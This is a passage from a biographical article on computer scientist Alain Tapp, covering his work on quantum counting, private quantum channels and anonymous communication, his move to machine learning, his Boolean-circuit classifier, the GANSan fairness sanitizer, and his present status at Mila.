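The same rotation can reveal how many solutions exist. If t of N inputs are solutions, then sin²θ = t/N, so more solutions make the arrow turn faster. Measuring how fast it turns therefore gives an estimate of t. The 1996 paper sketched this idea, and Brassard, Høyer and Tapp worked it out in *Quantum Counting* in 1998.

The computer prepares a counter in an equal superposition of the numbers 0 to M − 1, then applies as many rounds as the counter shows. The amplitudes now rise and fall regularly along the counter. A quantum Fourier transform, which Peter Shor's factoring algorithm also uses to find a period, turns this rhythm into a number y that the computer can measure. The estimate of t is N sin²(πy/M). With probability at least 8/π², or about 81 percent, it differs from t by no more than

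2π√(t(N − t))/M + π²N/M².

Suppose 10,000 of 1,000,000 inputs are solutions and M is 1,000. The estimate is then probably within about 635 of the true number, whereas testing 1,000 inputs at random would typically give an error of about 3,100. Doubling the number of queries roughly halves the quantum error, while random sampling needs four times as many queries to halve its error.

A quantum algorithm can count the solutions among N inputs exactly with on the order of √(t(N − t)) queries, where t is the number of solutions and is neither 0 nor N. This is far fewer queries than a classical algorithm needs if solutions are rare, but if about half the inputs are solutions, the number of queries is proportional to N, as it is classically.

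Amplitude estimation extends counting to the success probability of any suitable quantum algorithm. It is useful because many quantities that people estimate by random sampling, such as the expected payoff of a financial contract, can be written as such a probability. The survey *Quantum algorithms* (2023) lists amplitude amplification and estimation "among the most widely used quantum primitives", or standard parts for building other algorithms. The low-memory collision algorithm, for example, runs one search inside another.

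Researchers are still simplifying the method. *Adaptive complete quantum search with unknown number of solutions* (2026) describes a version by Suzuki and colleagues that omits the counter and the Fourier transform. It measures after several different numbers of rounds and finds the probability that best fits all the results. Another version, by Lee and Nam, keeps any solutions it finds while estimating their number.

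### Private quantum channels

Tapp studied how long a secret key must be to encrypt quantum data with perfect secrecy. Ordinary data needs one key bit per message bit. Alice flips the message bits wherever a random key has a 1, and Bob flips them back. Claude Shannon proved that no shorter key gives perfect secrecy. Tapp, Mosca and colleagues proved that n qubits need exactly 2n key bits, even though a qubit's amplitudes can take infinitely many values.

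Alice uses two key bits for each qubit. The first determines whether she swaps |0⟩ and |1⟩, and the second whether she flips the sign of |1⟩. Bob has the same key and undoes both steps. For an eavesdropper without the key, every measurement of the qubit has two equally likely outcomes. The first key bit alone would hide whether a qubit was |0⟩ or |1⟩, but it would leave the state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 unchanged.

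It was harder to prove that no scheme can use a shorter key, even if Alice adds extra qubits to the message. The proof shows that any scheme for hiding n qubits can also hide 2n ordinary bits. Alice encodes each pair of bits as one of the four Bell states and encrypts only one qubit of each state, since the other qubit reveals nothing by itself. The proof then extends Shannon's theorem to messages sent one way over a quantum channel, so hiding 2n bits, and therefore n qubits, requires 2n key bits.

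Boykin and Roychowdhury independently proved the same limit for schemes without extra qubits. Ambainis joined as an author on the conference version of the paper later in 2000.

### Anonymous communication

With Broadbent, Tapp returned to secure multiparty computation, the subject of his master's thesis. General methods with perfect secrecy require most participants to be honest. *Information-theoretic security without an honest majority* (Broadbent and Tapp, 2007) gave six protocols that keep inputs private no matter how many participants cheat. Each protocol handles a specific task, such as voting, vetoing or sending anonymous messages.

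Broadbent and Tapp started from David Chaum's dining cryptographers protocol, which lets a group learn whether the sum of their secret bits is odd or even, and nothing else. They noticed that anyone can make this result random by choosing a random bit, and nobody can undo that. In their veto protocol, people who object enter random bits and everyone else enters 0. If the sum is ever odd, somebody has objected, but nobody can tell who. After s repetitions, the chance of missing an objection is at most 1 in 2^s.

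Brassard, Joseph Fitzsimons and Sébastien Gambs joined them to do the same for quantum messages in *Anonymous quantum communication* (Brassard, Broadbent and colleagues, 2007). The participants first share an entangled state and test it. Everyone except the sender and receiver then measures their qubit, which leaves those two with a Bell pair, although only the sender knows who holds the other half.

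The sender next checks for sabotage, using a scheme Tapp published with Crépeau and others in 2002 for detecting changes to quantum messages. If the check passes, the sender teleports the message. Because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, a failed transmission could destroy the only copy of the message. If the receiver is honest, the protocol almost always prevents this by leaving the message with the sender when something goes wrong.

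The protocol requires a private quantum channel between every two participants and a way to broadcast ordinary messages to all of them. Any single participant can stop it, but doing so reveals neither the message nor who was communicating.

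## When and why did Tapp move into machine learning, and what is Tapp's role now?

Tapp began moving into machine learning at least two years before he joined Mila. In September 2014, he wrote in *A new approach in machine learning* (Tapp, 2014) that he had worked on cryptography, quantum computing and complexity theory "before making a big move to machine learning". He also thanked Yoshua Bengio, the deep learning researcher who founded Mila, for taking him as an intern during a six-month sabbatical. Tapp was already a full professor, and Bengio was a colleague at DIRO. Tapp had done most of the work in the report before the sabbatical, so his interest in the field must have begun earlier.

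According to his web page, Tapp later became an associate member of Mila in 2016 and of RALI, an applied computational linguistics laboratory, in 2018. He has also belonged to IVADO, a data science consortium in Montreal, since its creation.

### A first attempt with Boolean circuits

Tapp's first idea for machine learning came from his old fields. A Boolean circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes a few bits and outputs one bit. Complexity theorists have proved many of their deepest results about such circuits, and Tapp was surprised that machine learning used them so little. He proposed sorting data into two classes with a tree of gates instead of a neural network, which adds and multiplies real numbers. The gates at the bottom read randomly chosen bits of the input, such as pixels of an image, and the gate at the top outputs the class.

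Training the tree means choosing what each gate does. A gate with k inputs is a table with 2^k entries, one for each combination of input bits, so there are 65,536 possible gates when k = 4. Tapp avoided searching through them all by filling in the entries one at a time. Each entry becomes 0 or 1 by a majority vote among the training examples that produce that combination. Suppose a gate reads two pixels and there are 100 training images:

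| Pixels | Images in class 0 | Images in class 1 | Gate's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 30 | 5 | 0 |
| 01 | 10 | 15 | 1 |
| 10 | 4 | 16 | 1 |
| 11 | 12 | 8 | 0 |

This gate is right for 73 of the 100 images. Tapp kept the majority rule only for the top gate. If class 0 were in the majority in all four rows of a lower gate, that gate would always output 0 and give the gates above it no information. He therefore chose lower gates that gave as much information as possible about the class, even when that made them less accurate by themselves.

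He then improved the tree by trial and error. The program changes one randomly chosen input at the bottom and keeps the change if the classifier gets better. Tapp's standard tree has 21,845 gates, but each change affects only the eight gates between that input and the top, so a trial takes little computation. He warned that too many trials can make the tree overfit the training data.

The main attraction was speed. Each gate handles single bits, so a 64-bit processor can work on 64 examples at once. Training the standard tree on 50,000 examples took about 10.6 seconds, or 2.5 seconds when Tapp used all six cores of his computer.

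Tapp wrote that the method seemed to do significantly better than neural networks with one hidden layer, and that it could beat deep networks in some contexts. These claims about accuracy need more caution, because he compared the method with published results from 2007, and deep learning had improved a great deal by 2014. He called the report a draft and did not intend to publish it formally as it was. He planned further reports, including one on special-purpose chips, but dblp's *Alain Tapp* lists no later paper with a title about learning Boolean circuits.

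### Did the quantum work stop?

Tapp's quantum work had tapered off before the move to Mila. The last new quantum project that dblp lists, with Brassard and Touchette on noisy communication, was first published in 2013. Its journal version came out only in 2019, so Tapp seems at first to have been publishing in both fields that year.

Tapp continued producing new work on classical cryptography for slightly longer. He and his co-authors released papers on zero-knowledge proofs (ways to prove a statement without revealing anything else) and on "crypto-democracy" in 2014, and one on secure multiparty computation in 2015. His two entries for 2016 are the conference version of the zero-knowledge paper and an encyclopedia article on the collision algorithm.

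dblp lists no publications by Tapp for 2017 or 2018, then four new machine learning papers in 2019 and two in 2020. The only entry for 2021 is the journal version of a 2019 paper, and there was nothing later as of the list's October 2025 update. Tapp's web page still lists quantum computing and cryptography among his interests, but he seems to have stopped taking on new quantum projects by about 2014.

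### Reasons for the change

Tapp realised how important artificial intelligence was and took the opportunity to move into the field, according to the Finding Genius Podcast's description of its April 2018 interview with him. The description also calls him fully committed to AI. This is the clearest stated reason for the move, but it is the programme's summary, not a quotation from Tapp. In his 2014 report, Tapp mentioned the move without explaining it.

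Tapp's sabbatical with Bengio's group, a leading deep learning group that was also nearby, may have given him the opportunity to move into machine learning. He had also stepped down as director of INTRIQ in 2012 and stopped being a regular member in 2013, so he had fewer commitments in quantum research by then. But he may have left INTRIQ because he was already losing interest in the subject, and the dates fit either explanation.

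### Language and other machine learning work

Much of Tapp's work in machine learning concerned language. He co-wrote *Towards Lossless Encoding of Sentences*, a 2019 conference paper, with Gabriele Prato, Mathieu Duchesneau and Sarath Chandar. Chandar Lab's *People* page lists Prato as a doctoral student co-supervised by Tapp, with research areas in language processing, large language models and the consolidation of knowledge.

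Tapp also prepared a lecture on discrete word embeddings, but its date is unknown. Programs that process language usually turn each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that words with similar uses get similar lists. The numbers can normally take any value, but in a discrete embedding each feature can take only certain separate values. Tapp planned to show that a language model can learn discrete features that correspond well to the meanings of words if it is trained with the right cost function, the measure of error that training tries to reduce.

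This takes up a difficulty that Tapp pointed out in the 2014 report when he discussed autoencoders, which are networks that learn to compress data and then reconstruct it. A neural network learns by making many small changes to its numbers, each in the direction that reduces the error. A bit cannot change slightly, so this method does not work directly on binary features. Tapp was still optimistic that a binary autoencoder could work.

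His other papers vary more in topic. One from 2019 is about helping neural networks detect inputs unlike their training data. The two from 2020 are about soccer-playing robots, which train in simulation before competing in the real world.

### Hiding a sensitive attribute with GANSan

Tapp's work on fairness is closer to his past in cryptography. He did it with Sébastien Gambs, who had worked with him on anonymous quantum messages in 2007, and several of Gambs's colleagues. Their method, GANSan (Generative Adversarial Network Sanitizer), alters personal data to make a sensitive attribute, such as gender or ethnic origin, hard to infer. *Adversarial training approach for local data debiasing* (Aïvodji, Bidet and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an employer that offers job applicants a tool for removing traces of race from their profiles. Applicants would run the tool on their own devices,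 so the employer would never receive the original profiles.

Deleting the sensitive attribute is not enough, because other attributes may be correlated with it. A postcode, for example, may reveal a person's ethnic origin. GANSan therefore also changes the remaining attributes, but as little as possible.

The authors treat fairness as a kind of secrecy. If nobody can tell which group a person belongs to, nobody can discriminate on that basis. To measure secrecy, they take a program that tries to guess the group, find how often it is wrong for each of the two groups, and average the two rates. If S is the sensitive attribute, with values 0 and 1, this balanced error rate (BER) is

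BER = ½ [P(guess ≠ 0 | S = 0) + P(guess ≠ 1 | S = 1)].

A BER of 0 means the program is always right, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading when one group is much larger. If 90 percent of people belong to one group, a program that always guesses that group is right 90 percent of the time, but it is wrong about everyone in the other group, so its BER is 0.5.

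If no method of guessing people's groups from the altered data has a BER below 0.5, every decision based only on that data must accept the two groups at equal rates, which researchers call demographic parity. Suppose an employer used the data to accept 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other. Guessing that accepted people belong to the first group and rejected people to the second would then be wrong 40 percent of the time in each group, for a BER of 0.4.

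GANSan trains two neural networks against each other:

1. The sanitizer takes a batch of complete records, including the sensitive attribute, and adds random noise. It outputs altered records without that attribute.
2. The discriminator tries to guess the missing attribute from the altered records.
3. The sanitizer adjusts itself to make the discriminator's guesses worse while keeping the records close to the originals.
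4. The discriminator trains on newly altered records to improve its guesses, and the cycle repeats.

The sanitizer tries to minimise

α(½ − BER) + (1 − α)d,

where d measures how much the records have changed. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two aims. At α = 0, the sanitizer can simply copy the other attributes. At α = 1, it could give everyone the same profile, which would hide the attribute perfectly and make the data useless.

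The team ran into this second problem even while penalising changes. With the usual ways of measuring d, the sanitizer always produced the same profile. The final training procedure calculates separate losses and adjusts the sanitizer for each in turn, instead of using a single total.

Aïvodji and colleagues tested GANSan on real data in four scenarios. To see what was lost by making the data fairer, they measured how much the sanitizer changed the data and how accurate a classifier was after training on the result. Some loss is unavoidable when the groups differ in the outcome that the classifier has to predict. Suppose two equally large groups of job applicants have acceptance rates of 60 and 40 percent in the original records. The sanitizer also alters these recorded decisions, and it has to change at least one in ten to make the rates equal.

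Whether this is fair depends on why the rates differ. Changing the original decisions may correct an injustice if they were biased, but equal rates would hide a real difference between the groups in some relevant qualification. The authors note that another standard, equalized odds, is more suitable when the underlying rates differ. It requires equal acceptance rates among people with the same true outcome, rather than among all members of each group.

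Many earlier methods turn a profile into abstract numbers that a person cannot read, but GANSan's output keeps ordinary attributes such as age or occupation. Another method, FairGAN, also produces readable data, but it generates a new synthetic dataset and cannot alter a particular person's profile, as GANSan can. GANSan can also be used without knowing what the recipient will do with the data.

However, GANSan's secrecy is much weaker than that of Tapp's private quantum channel, which provably reveals nothing to anyone without the key. GANSan's training shows only that one discriminator failed to infer the sensitive attribute, and a better one might. Training the sanitizer also requires collecting data that includes that attribute, even though applicants can later keep their own profiles private.

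The random noise makes the original profile harder to reconstruct, but it can also give the same person a different profile each time. An applicant could run the tool repeatedly and submit the most flattering result, unless the employer found a way to prevent this.

The GANSan paper appeared in the journal *Algorithms* in 2021. Tapp's share of the work is unclear because the authors are listed alphabetically. In *Fairwashing* (2019), Tapp, Aïvodji, Gambs and three others warned that explanations of a model's decisions can make an unfair model look fair.

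### Public views on AI

In the April 2018 interview with the Finding Genius Podcast, Tapp said he thought it important for people to be concerned about what machine learning means for the future of humanity, but he considered some common doomsday scenarios unlikely given the technology of the time. He also talked about his interest in neural networks with memory and in machines that are better at answering questions in a dialogue.

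Since 2018, machines have become far better at answering questions, and AI in general has become much more capable. Tapp based his assessment on the technology of that time, so it is not a reliable guide to what he thinks now.

### Present role

Tapp's association with Mila has probably ended. Mila's directory entry for him, *Alain Tapp*, listed his status as "Alumni" in late October 2026, as did the French version that autumn. Tapp's own page still describes him as an associate member, but the latest date on it is 2018, so it is probably out of date. When he left is unclear.

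Tapp may still be a professor at DIRO, but neither his page nor Mila's directory confirms it. His page gives him that title, but it is too old to be strong evidence for 2026. The "Alumni" label does not rule it out, because a professor can leave Mila and keep a university post. The lack of papers in dblp after 2021 does not rule it out either, because dblp does not record teaching or supervision.
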